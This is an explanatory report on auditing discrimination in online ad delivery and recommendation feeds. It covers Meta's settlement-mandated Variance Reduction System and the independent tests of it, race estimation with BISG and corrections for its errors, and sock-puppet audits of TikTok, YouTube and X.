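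The 2019 and 2024 audits counted people instead of impressions, which avoids counting the same person repeatedly for one ad, but the observations are still not fully independent. The same person can see both ads, and if Facebook adjusts delivery in response to early clicks, those clicks will affect who sees the ad later. The audiences of two identical ads could therefore differ by more than the z-test allows for. Auditors could measure this difference by running such a pair as a control.

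This problem is unlikely to explain the main findings on Facebook. For the sales jobs, z was at least 11, and it would still be about 7 if each person had seen the ad 2.3 times on average. The direction of the skew, which doesn't depend on counting impressions, is also evidence. It matched the existing workforces in all nine comparisons. If chance alone had determined which ad in each pair reached relatively more women, the probability of that would be 1 in 512.

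## What happened when Meta had to correct the skew?

Meta agreed to change its advertising system in two American legal settlements. The first, in 2019, mainly limited what advertisers could do. The second, in 2022, required Meta to correct its own delivery of housing ads. Outside auditors later found that the correction reduced skew but that advertisers reached fewer people for the same money.

### Taking choices away from advertisers

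In 2016, ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. Facebook had used its data about users to sort them into "ethnic affinity" categories. According to the Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a later lawsuit against Meta, the categories included "African American (US)", "Asian American (US)" and several Hispanic groups. An advertiser could use these categories to keep an ad for a flat or a job away from black users.

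Civil rights groups sued, and in 2019 Facebook settled with one of them, the National Fair Housing Alliance. Facebook removed the affinity categories, which it had renamed "multicultural affinity". But the Equal Rights Center points out that Facebook still offered a category called "African-American Culture", which a 2021 study found was even better at reaching African American users than the old category.

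Facebook also had a tool called Lookalike Audiences, which took an advertiser's list of customers and found other users who resembled them. For housing, job and credit ads, it introduced a version called Special Ad Audiences that was meant to disregard traits such as gender. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues audited both tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022). Imana and colleagues report that the audit found the demographic bias persisted despite the settlement.

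Ignoring a trait does not remove its influence if other data reveal it indirectly. Suppose a building firm uploads a list of its staff, most of them men. A tool that ignores gender may still look for people who follow the same football clubs and buy the same work boots as the staff, and most of the people it finds will be men.

Restrictions on advertisers also do not address skew in ad delivery. In 2019, ProPublica looked up real job ads in Facebook's public ad library. A Chicago-based branch of a construction union had done what it could to reach women. Its ads showed female members and did not target either gender, yet about two-thirds of the people who saw them were men. ProPublica had no paired ad to compare them with, so bids from other advertisers may have caused part of the skew.

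### The Justice Department's case

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development investigated Facebook's housing ads and referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued Meta on 21 June 2022. During the investigation, the government ran its own tests of ad delivery, sending 150 housing ads to people living near two towns, one 60% black and the other 90% white. The users were similar in income, sex, age and location. Ads for homes in each town went disproportionately to users of that town's majority race.

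The government alleged that further tests had ruled out one possible defence, that people were simply seeing homes in the town where they wanted to live. It also found that white users were less likely to get a housing ad with a picture of a black family than an otherwise identical ad with a white family, much as Kaplan and colleagues found for career ads. No court examined these tests, because Meta settled.

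A judge approved the settlement on 27 June, six days after the government filed the case. Meta paid $115,054, the highest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The sum was trivial for Meta, but the company also had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build software to deliver those ads more evenly, which it called the Variance Reduction System.

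### How the system measures skew

The system compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. For each group, such as women, it calculates two figures.

The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the ad's target audience received on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, from any advertiser. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences between them, ignoring minus signs:

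variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but an ad delivers 40% of its impressions to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the eligible ratios, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men. (Statisticians use "variance" for something else, the average squared distance from the mean.)

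Meta uses the gender people state in their profiles. It guesses their race from their surnames and ZIP codes, sorting them into four groups (African American, Hispanic, white and other).

Women's eligible ratio is their share of the ad impressions the target audience received in the past month, not their share of the audience. If an ad targets 100 men who saw 40 ads each last month and 100 women who saw 60 each, women received 6,000 of the 10,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 60%. An ad that gives women 60% of its impressions then has no variance. This baseline depends on how much each group uses Meta's platforms and how many ads Meta has been showing them. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the civil rights research group Upturn, recommends a goal that does not depend on past ad delivery.

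Under this formula, an ad can also exclude a small group and still have a low variance. If Hispanic users have an eligible ratio of 8% and an ad reaches none of them, while the other groups share the extra impressions, the variance is only 8%. That ad would pass a 10% limit but not a 5% one.

### Changing the bids

Once an advertiser labels an ad as housing, employment or credit, the system checks its variance at intervals and adjusts delivery by changing bids. It adds a multiplier to the formula that decides which ad a user sees:

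total value = advertiser bid × multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The made-up job ad from earlier had a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05. It was worth 0.15 for Ann, who had a 1% chance of clicking, and 0.35 for Ben, who had a 3% chance. A shoe ad worth 0.25 for each of them beat it for Ann but not for Ben.

With a multiplier of 2.5, the job ad's value for Ann rises to 10 × 2.5 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.30, and Ann sees it. The system could instead remove the difference by applying a multiplier of 0.5 for Ben, which would lower the ad's value for him to 10 × 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.20. Neither of them would then see it.

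A machine-learning model raises or lowers each bid, based on which adjustment it predicts will reduce the variance. Its inputs are the latest variance measurement and a string of numbers that summarises the user. It does not receive the user's race or gender. Advertisers cannot see the multiplier applied to their bids or what it costs them.

### What Meta promised

In January 2023, the Justice Department announced that it had agreed targets with Meta. The table shows the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit. The targets differed for ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with at least 1,000.

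| Limit on variance | Gender, 300 or more impressions | Gender, 1,000 or more | Estimated race, 300 or more | Estimated race, 1,000 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Almost one in five of the larger ads could therefore miss the looser limit for race without Meta breaking the agreement.

A consultancy called Guidehouse checked compliance every four months. The Justice Department said that Meta would have to supply any information needed to verify the results. But according to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta had compiled. It ran no test ads and got no data on costs. Meta paid for the reviews, though the government had approved Guidehouse as the reviewer.

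### An outside test of the correction

Imana and colleagues carried out what they believe was the first independent test. They ran two copies of each ad, one labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and one without a label. Meta's rules require advertisers to label real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

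The researchers tested race and gender separately and used three audiences for each, which made 36 pairs of ads. Without Meta's correction system, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender tests show less about the system's effect, because variance was under 5% in 15 of the 18 without it.

Across all the pairs, the system also lowered the average number of people the labelled ads reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because if $20 reaches 9.82% fewer people, each person costs about 10.9% more to reach.

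Some extra cost is to be expected, because the system shows an ad to people it would otherwise not have reached, and they may cost more to reach. To find out whether the increase was unavoidable, the researchers tried the simpler method of splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for black men, black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than the Variance Reduction System did for the same money.

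Equal spending does not guarantee equal numbers of impressions, and most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using its own estimates of users' race. The researchers present the method as evidence that a cheaper correction is possible rather than as a finished solution.

### Job and credit ads

The settlement covers only housing, but Meta also chose to use the system for employment and credit ads. Imana and colleagues checked whether it worked equally well for those ads by running the hair-product ad with each label on three audiences.

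With no label, 60–65% of the impressions went to black users. The housing label lowered this share to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. With the employment or credit label, the share was still 55–60%, a variance of roughly 13–18%, well above the 10% limit for housing.

This broke no agreement, because Meta had promised no particular result for these ads. The evidence also comes from a single ad, for a hair product unrelated to jobs or credit, and the system might behave differently with an ad for a real job. Still, the same ad got a much stronger correction in the category where a court was supervising Meta.

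### How secure are these findings?

The auditors could not see the eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that had the system switched on. This is partly circular, because if the system had used the wrong target every time, the average would have been wrong too and the variances would still have looked small. The one independent check was the matched audience, which Meta estimated to be about 43% black and 45% male, very close to the 42% and 45% the auditors had calculated.

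The two copies of each ad also ran on separate audiences so that they would not compete for the same people. Other advertisers may therefore have bid more for one audience than for the other. Such a difference is unlikely to explain why racial variance fell below the limit in every test, but it could much more easily have caused a change of about 10% in reach.

To save money, the researchers did not repeat the race tests on flipped lists. A repeat would have shown whether people in some regions simply saw more ads. The system also took a few hours to start working, so tests that lasted only a day may understate how well it corrects a longer campaign.

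Labelling an ad as housing may also have affected more than the bids. The Equal Rights Center cites a 2023 report in which Meta describes other changes to how it delivers housing, job and credit ads, such as no longer considering protected traits that people have reported. Those changes may account for some of the fall in variance or the rise in cost.

### Three gaps in the settlement

Besides testing the software, Imana and colleagues criticise the terms that the government accepted. They first object that the targets count impressions, and would count the people reached instead. If a housing ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender gets half the impressions. If the eligible ratio is also 50%, the variance is zero, although the ad has reached 100 men and only one woman.

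The targets also give every ad the same weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could meet them by correcting small campaigns and leaving the largest alone. To gauge the possible effect, the researchers examined almost 33,000 American political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes impression figures. The largest 19% of the ads accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving nearly four-fifths of impressions uncorrected.

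There is no evidence that Meta did this. The targets were slightly stricter for ads with at least 1,000 impressions, which suggests that both sides expected the system to work better on bigger campaigns. The reviewer could settle the question by checking which ads missed the limit, or the government could set separate targets for small and large advertisers.

The third objection is that Meta can meet the targets by levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-off group less while the other gains nothing. This happened to Ben when the multiplier was 0.5. The settlement does not require Meta to keep total impressions from falling.

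Unlike the other two, this objection has some experimental support. The researchers looked at the six pairs of hair-product ads, which without correction went mostly to black users and women. In four of the six, fewer people in both groups saw the ad when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a similar gain in the other. If the same happened to an ad for flats that had mostly reached white people, its audience would become more balanced while fewer black people heard about the flats.

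Six pairs of one ad are limited evidence for that claim, and the paper does not show the same breakdown for the other five products. The researchers also published a correction because they had miscalculated the figures for men, though this did not change their conclusions.

### Meta's case

Meta argues that personalised ads benefit users because they are more relevant. It also claims that any discrepancies will even out at scale, according to Brody (2025), in the commentary *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. Brody is a lawyer who led the team that developed the case against Meta.

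Meta has accepted part of the criticism, however. In its 2023 report on the new system, Meta cited Ali and colleagues' 2019 audit and acknowledged that faulty predictions could lead it to show some ads to a group too rarely. It also said that in markets such as American housing, people's preferences may reflect past injustice. A system that predicted those preferences perfectly would then reproduce that injustice.

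Meta can also say that it did what the government asked. The government agreed to count impressions and treat all ads alike, and the Justice Department concluded in 2023 that the system would substantially reduce variances. The outside test supports that conclusion for race. Meta then voluntarily extended the system to jobs and credit, and planned to include insurance and other financial products from early 2025.

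Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then or to what standard. An outsider could find out fairly cheaply by repeating the test. The original 36 pairs had a combined budget of $1,440, and the difference for the hair-product ad was so large that a few pairs might be enough. If the housing label no longer moved the ad's audience towards the eligible ratio, that would probably mean Meta had switched the system off or weakened it.

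### A lawsuit built on an audit

Meta's correction does not cover education. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., sued Meta over college ads. The suit relies mainly on the 2024 audit by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, which found that ads for for-profit colleges reached a higher proportion of black users than ads for public ones.

The Equal Rights Center relies on two local laws. Under the D.C. Human Rights Act, it argues that Facebook and Instagram must serve everyone equally, that personalised ads are part of the service, and that black users get a worse version of it. It alleges both that Meta treats people differently because of race and that its practices have a disparate impact, meaning unequal results even if the practices are neutral. Under a consumer protection law, it argues that Meta deceives users by telling them their ads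 are chosen for relevance when race plays a part.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused Meta's request to dismiss the case on 24 July 2025, in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. Meta had relied on Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what others publish. Williams held that the protection did not apply at this stage because the alleged harm came from Meta's steering of the ads, not from their content, even though Meta would have had no ads to steer if colleges had not placed them.

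Brody considers the decision a model for other states, particularly as the federal government retreats from enforcing civil rights law. But at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Williams decided that the alleged conduct would be unlawful if proved, and did not assess the audit.

If the case reaches trial, the plaintiff will need evidence that the audits don't provide. The auditors placed their own ads and showed them to voters in North Carolina and Florida, while the lawsuit concerns black users in Washington. Meta has objected that the complaint doesn't specify how many of them, if any, received such ads, but the D.C. Superior Court said this was a question for later. Paired ads can show that Meta's software produced an unequal result, but not that it used race to do so. Plaintiffs may be able to obtain internal records that outside auditors can't,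 as the government did when it investigated Facebook's housing ads.

The hardest legal question may be whether relevance is a defence. If black users do click more often on ads for for-profit colleges, Meta could argue that it is giving people what they want. Brody answers with *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railway dining. The railway had argued that few black passengers wanted to eat in the dining car, but the court held that average demand did not justify refusing a seat to an individual passenger. By the same reasoning, a prediction about what other black users will click on does not help a black student who wants to attend a public university. *Henderson* rested on a federal transport law, and Williams has not ruled on whether its reasoning applies to advertising.

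The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue* reports that a California court has also allowed a discrimination suit against Meta to continue despite Section 230. That suit concerns age and gender restrictions on ads and the Lookalike Audience tool, which advertisers choose to use. The Washington case is harder to bring because it challenges only the delivery system, so it depends heavily on paired ads. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the Washington case as ongoing.

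## What if the auditor has to guess people's race or gender?

The audits of racial skew in Facebook ads relied on public voter files that list each voter's race. Only Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina have such files, according to Dasanaike's *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026). Most states, including California, don't ask people's race when they register to vote (*Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*, 2026), so an auditor testing whether Facebook skews job ads in Los Angeles has no such file to start from.

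Many platforms choose not to ask users for their race because of privacy concerns. Meta and LinkedIn invite users to volunteer it, but outside auditors can't see the answers. Gender is easier to find, but some users don't state one. Auditors, companies and regulators therefore often estimate the missing trait.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method in the social and health sciences is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026). It combines census data on the racial mix of people with a given surname and on where people of each race live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

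P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / sum over all races r′ of [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

The left side is the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to race r. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r, and P(g | r) is the share of all people of race r who live in that area. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities for all races add up to 1.

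The table applies the formula to one man, with invented numbers.

| Race | Share of people with his surname | Residents of his area per 100,000 people of that race nationally | Product | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 77% |
| White | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 15% |
| Other | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 8% |

One man's surname alone gives a 50% chance that he is black, and his address raises it to 77%. If he moved to an area where the figures for black and white residents were swapped, the chance would fall to 22%, and an auditor who labels people by their most probable race would count him as white.

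The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This isn't quite true, since relatives who share a name often live near each other. Marriage causes a larger problem. Dasanaike took voters whose race is on file and tested a version of the formula that also includes first names. It correctly labelled 65% of Asian men but only 55% of Asian women, and 86% of Hispanic men but 79% of Hispanic women. Many of the mislabelled women had taken the surname of a partner of another race. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had done so, the method correctly labelled 11% using their current surname and 51% using their earlier one.

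Two figures can describe the accuracy of a method for estimating race. In North Carolina data from Xin and colleagues, 74% of the voters labelled black were black, but only 65% of black voters got that label. An auditor who builds an audience from estimated race mainly needs the first figure, because it shows what share of the people on the "black" list belong there.

### How wrong labels hide skew

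Suppose a platform shows an ad to 6% of the white users in an audience and 4% of the black users. The auditor has estimated everyone's race, and a fifth of the people labelled white are black, while a fifth of those labelled black are white. The ad then reaches 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 4% = 5.6% of the people labelled white and 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 6% = 4.4% of those labelled black. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 1.2 percentage points, when the true gap is 2.

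In general, mislabelling multiplies the measured gap by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the shares of wrong labels on the two lists. Here both shares are 0.2, so the measured gap is 0.6 times the true one, and detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many people (1/0.6²).

Error rates on real lists can be much higher. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters and labelled people whose probability for one race exceeded 50%. Half of those labelled black were not black, and almost 18% of those labelled white were not white. If the probabilities had been accurate, more than half of those labelled black would have been black, so BISG must have overestimated their probability of being black. With error rates like these, the measured gap between black and white users is only about a third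 of the true gap.

Wrong labels don't create skew by themselves. If an ad reaches 5% of every group, it also reaches about 5% of the people on any list, however badly the auditor has labelled them.

Errors in guessing race can exaggerate a real difference if they are related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues matched North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when the researchers used self-reported race, and $3.42 higher when they used estimated race. This is probably because address affects both the premium and the estimate of race. A white person in a mostly black area is more likely to be labelled black and also faces that area's premium.

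The same could happen with ads. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of black and white users, split between two districts, and ignores race when it delivers an ad. The ad reaches 4% of people in the first district, where 80% of black users live, and 6% in the second, where 80% of white users live. It therefore reaches 4.4% of black users and 5.6% of white users. An auditor who guesses race from district alone would measure 4% and 6%, a gap of 2 percentage points instead of 1.2.

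### Correcting for wrong labels

Imana and colleagues propose a correction that calculates the true rates from the measured ones. In the first example, the auditor measures rates of 5.6% and 4.4% and knows that a fifth of the people on each list belong to the other group. If x and y are the true percentages for white and black users, then 0.8x + 0.2y = 5.6 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 4.4. Solving these equations gives true rates of 6% for white users and 4% for black users.

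In a real audit, the auditor first measures the error rates of the race guesses on people whose race is known. The auditor then uses the platform's report on the first ad to solve for two unknowns, a base delivery rate R and a skew S, assuming the ad reaches a share R × S of black users and R × (2 − S) of white users. An S of 1 means no skew, while 0.87 means black users see the ad 13% less often than the base rate and white users 13% more often. The auditor uses R and S to estimate how many viewers of each race the ad really had, then runs the usual z-test on those estimates.

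The researchers worked through a case with an audience of 30,000, a base rate of 6.5% and an S of 0.87 for the first ad. The second ad had no skew.

| Data the auditor uses | Black share of first ad's viewers | Black share of second ad's viewers | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True race | 43.5% | 50.0% | 4.07 |
| Estimated race | 47.8% | 50.0% | 1.39 |
| Estimated race, corrected | 27.6% | 33.1% | 3.73 |

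The corrected shares are lower because only a third of the people in the supposedly balanced audience were black. The researchers tested only for skew against black users, so the threshold for z at the 5% significance level was 1.64. Without the correction, the auditor would have missed the skew.

They also simulated other audiences and stricter cut-offs for assigning a race. The next table shows the skews that the auditor would have detected using people's true race but missed using uncorrected estimates of it. Each figure is the percentage by which delivery to black users fell below the base rate.

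| Audience | 50% cut-off | 70% cut-off | 90% cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9–27% | 9–19% | 9–13% |
| 30,000 | 5–15% | 5–10% | 5–8% |
| 150,000 | 1–6% | 1–4% | 1–3% |

In the ranges they examined closely, the correction recovered the missed skew. They have not tried it on real ads.

The corrected z-scores are too high, though. Dividing the measured gap by 0.6 recovers the true gap on average, but it also enlarges any chance difference between the lists, so the auditor has no more evidence than before. Imana and colleagues run the test as if they had counted the corrected numbers directly. This test would find skew in about one in four or five audits of a platform that had none, instead of one in 20, according to a rough calculation based on the error rates in their example. The researchers acknowledge that they model only the expected error, not its variation.

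The correction is therefore more useful for estimating the size of a skew than for proving that one exists. To test for a skew, the auditor can run the ordinary test on the labelled lists, with a larger audience or more reliable labels. A stricter cut-off makes the labels more reliable but excludes people whose names and addresses don't clearly indicate one race, which makes the audience less typical and harder to assemble.

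The method also assumes that there are only two groups of interest, that the second ad is neutral, and that the platform's skew follows people's true race. Imana and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that Meta's delivery system uses detailed data on behaviour, which probably reflects race better than a surname does. The error rates should come from the population the auditor is studying, but an auditor in California can't measure them from the state's voter file. Using North Carolina's rates instead would be risky, because names and neighbourhoods differ between the two states.

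### Users of unknown gender

Google Ads labels users as male, female or unknown. The unknown group can be large on a search engine because many people search without logging in. Earlier research suggests these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so an audit or campaign that leaves them out may miss people who are already disadvantaged. Imana and colleagues note in their audit of Meta's system for correcting skew that it also leaves out impressions for users of unknown gender when it calculates gender variance.

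Users whose race or gender is unknown also make any measurement of skew uncertain. Suppose 1,000 people see an ad, of whom 385 are men, 315 are women and 300 are of unknown gender. Men make up 55% of the users whose gender is known, but their share of the whole audience could be anywhere from 38.5% to 68.5%.

For *Into the Unknown*, researchers worked with an American state agency that used Google Search ads to promote a website for small-business owners and wanted to reach men and women equally. From April to November 2024, the agency ran one campaign designed to get as many clicks as possible and another to get "conversions", meaning further clicks on useful links on the website. Neither campaign targeted a gender.

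In January and February 2025, the researchers replaced each campaign with four smaller ones and split the budget equally between men and women. Google doesn't let advertisers target users of unknown gender separately, so the researchers grouped them with men in one campaign and with women in another. To keep the campaigns from competing, they alternated between two pairs. In the first pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men plus unknown users. In the second, one targeted men and the other targeted women plus unknown users. The table shows men's share of impressions, excluding unknown users.

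| Targeting | Click campaign | Conversion campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone (original) | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The researchers recommend including users of unknown gender as a compromise, because this cost less per impression than targeting one gender alone and excluded nobody. The evidence that it reduces skew is weak. In the click campaign, men's share fell by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error of about 1.4. The original campaigns also ran at a different time of year, so other market changes may have affected the comparison.

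Targeting one gender at a time had a clearer effect in the click campaign, but men still got more impressions even though the agency spent almost exactly half the money on each gender. Based on the figures, showing an ad to women cost about 10% more per impression. If prices had stayed the same, spending about 52% of the budget on women would have evened out the impressions. The researchers therefore advise advertisers to keep adjusting the split as costs change.

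They also advise agencies to secure access to campaign data in their contracts, because this agency's advertising contractor held the data and was slow to share it. They suggest that outreach through places such as libraries may work better than online ads for some groups. Advertisers can't split a budget by gender for American housing, job and credit ads, because they can't target those ads by gender.

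### Is it harmful to guess someone's race?

Guessing people's race or gender assigns them an identity they did not choose and may not recognise. *Into the Unknown* argues that platforms' guesses deny users control over how they are classified, and that classifying people only as male or female leaves out non-binary people. Guesses are also wrong more often for some people, such as Hispanic women who take a white husband's surname. European data protection law may treat a guessed trait as personal data and require the person's consent to use it.

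Wrong estimates can also harm the company under investigation. American lenders generally may not record applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators relied on estimates in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether estimates were reliable enough for cases with such serious legal and financial consequences. The insurance data partly support this concern, since using estimated race made the gap between black and white drivers look almost 30% larger.

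If auditors refused to estimate race, they couldn't measure racial skew in most of the United States unless they recruited enough volunteers. Imana and colleagues argue that their method creates no new privacy risk, because voter files are already public and platforms report only totals. This slightly understates the risk, because although anyone can estimate one person's race from a surname and ZIP code, a ready-made list of thousands of people sorted by race is easier to misuse. Auditors can reduce the risk by deleting the individual labels once they have built the audience.

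How an estimate is used matters more than the estimate itself. If an auditor mislabels the man in the first table, the total is off by one and he is unaffected, but if a lender uses his 77% probability to decide which loans to offer him, he may lose money even if the guess is right. Guessing is therefore easiest to justify when an auditor uses the labels only to count groups, publishes the error rates and has no practical way of asking people. Recruited volunteers can state their own race and gender, including people whom Google labels "unknown", but an auditor would need many volunteers to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

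## Which of these methods work on recommendation feeds?

A recommendation feed is a stream of posts or videos that a platform picks for each user, such as TikTok's For You page or YouTube's homepage. Most methods that auditors developed for search results, prices and ads also work on feeds, but auditors need more accounts and have to choose more carefully what to compare.

An auditor of a search engine can send one query from two accounts and compare the results, but a feed has no query to hold fixed. The platform chooses videos based on what the account has watched, liked and skipped, so each video can affect which one comes next. Suppose two identical accounts open TikTok at the same moment, both programmed to watch football and skip everything else. If only one of them happens to get a football clip, TikTok detects that account's interest first, and after a day the two feeds may look quite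 different.

Users' own choices also shape their feeds, so a feed full of angry political posts may reflect what the platform promotes, what the user tends to click on, or both.

### Identical accounts and long memories

Auditors of Google measured noise by sending identical requests at the same moment. On a feed, chance differences can grow over time, so the auditor has to run identical accounts, preferably more than two, throughout the audit. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) studied the controls TikTok gives users over their feeds by training a sock puppet and then cloning it, so that all the copies began with the same history. Some users complain that TikTok's "Not Interested" button doesn't work. Cloning suits a test of that complaint, because the auditor can press the button on one copy and not on the others.

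Waiting 11 minutes between searches was enough to remove carry-over on Google, but past viewing affects feeds for much longer. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had bots watch 30 videos from the viewing history of a real person who favoured far-right channels, then switch to the history of someone with moderate tastes. Far-right videos disappeared from YouTube's sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. A far-right history of 120 videos made the homepage slower to change.

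An auditor therefore can't make an account reusable just by leaving it idle. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each sock puppet only once. Hosseinmardi's team reused accounts but cleared their watch history between runs, and the first recommendations afterwards showed no trace of the earlier topics.

Sock puppets can also influence each other through the platform. If 80 copies of an account like the same obscure post, the platform may start recommending the post more widely. Using more copies gives a better measure of noise but also makes this interference worse.

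### A minor and an adult with the same interests

Solarova and colleagues adapted the idea of paired ads by pairing users instead, to test whether TikTok profiles minors for advertising. Each pair matched a minor's account (age 16 or 17) with an adult's (age 20 or 21) that had the same gender, German location and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). The ages were close so that differences would reflect legal status rather than generational tastes.

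In December 2025, the accounts spent a day searching for videos on their topic, then an hour a day for ten days on the For You page. A language model used each video's description to classify whether it matched the account's topic. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest. A second model classified 1,346 of the 7,095 videos the accounts encountered as advertising or promotion. Its labels for the type matched those of human checkers in roughly 90% of a sample.

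The researchers compared each account with accounts of the same age that had other interests. Of the 44 promotional videos by influencers and brands shown to the minor interested in gaming, 41 were about gaming, compared with none of the 193 shown to the other two minors. The figures for beauty and fitness were similar. These findings support the researchers' case for widening the European ban on profiling minors for ads. They don't show that TikTok targets promotion more closely than other videos, since the promotion in a feed that is mostly about gaming will also be mostly about gaming.

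The evidence that TikTok obeys the ban for the ads it sells is weaker. The three minors saw only 28 such ads, and the fitness account saw none. Three of the gaming account's seven ads were about gaming, compared with two of the beauty account's 21. The researchers found this difference significant using a z-test, but concluded that there was no consistent profiling. An exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a p-value of about 8%, and seven ads are too few to infer much from.

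The audit had only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it could not measure noise. Feeds can drift far, as they did for a fourth pair, which was interested in politics. Both accounts got many AI-generated satires and videos about Pakistani politics, which neither the model nor the human checkers could classify reliably, and the researchers dropped the pair. Other accounts with the same instructions might have been shown very different videos.

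The very small p-values for promotional videos also depend on treating each video as a separate observation, but all 237 of the minors' promotional videos came from three accounts, and 148 came from one. Feed auditors need to count accounts as well as videos, just as critics of Meta's settlement wanted people counted as well as impressions.

### Time order as a baseline

To claim that a feed promotes something, an auditor has to compare it with another feed. One option is a random selection of everything the platform could have shown, but outsiders can rarely see all of that. Meta compares the people who saw an ad with the people who were eligible to see it, which requires data that only Meta has. Audits of X, formerly Twitter, usually compare its ranked feed with the latest posts from the accounts a person follows, because X offers both.

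*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved and hid the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed at the same time. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

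The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Participants also felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets (0.17). The researchers tested 26 outcomes, and all the significant results remained significant after correction for that number of tests.

Both sets of tweets depended on whom the person followed, so that choice alone can't explain the difference. But people might prefer the angrier tweets from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them. The researchers asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so time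 spent is evidently a poor guide to what people say they want.

The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Each person's ten came from only about 20 tweets, so this feed may not show what a platform could achieve by ranking posts this way.

Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and ten tweets are a small part of a day's reading. Time order is also an imperfect baseline, because it favours accounts that post often and still reflects the algorithm's influence, since people tend to follow accounts the ranked feed has shown them.

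### Switching and reordering real feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that found direct evidence of that last problem. In the summer of 2023, the team randomly assigned active American users to X's ranked feed or its time-ordered one for about seven weeks. They worked without X's help by paying people to keep to their assigned feed, and 4,965 finished the study. The table compares participants according to the feed they had used before the experiment.

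| Outcome | Time order, stayed | Time order, switched to ranked | Ranked, stayed | Ranked, switched to time order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

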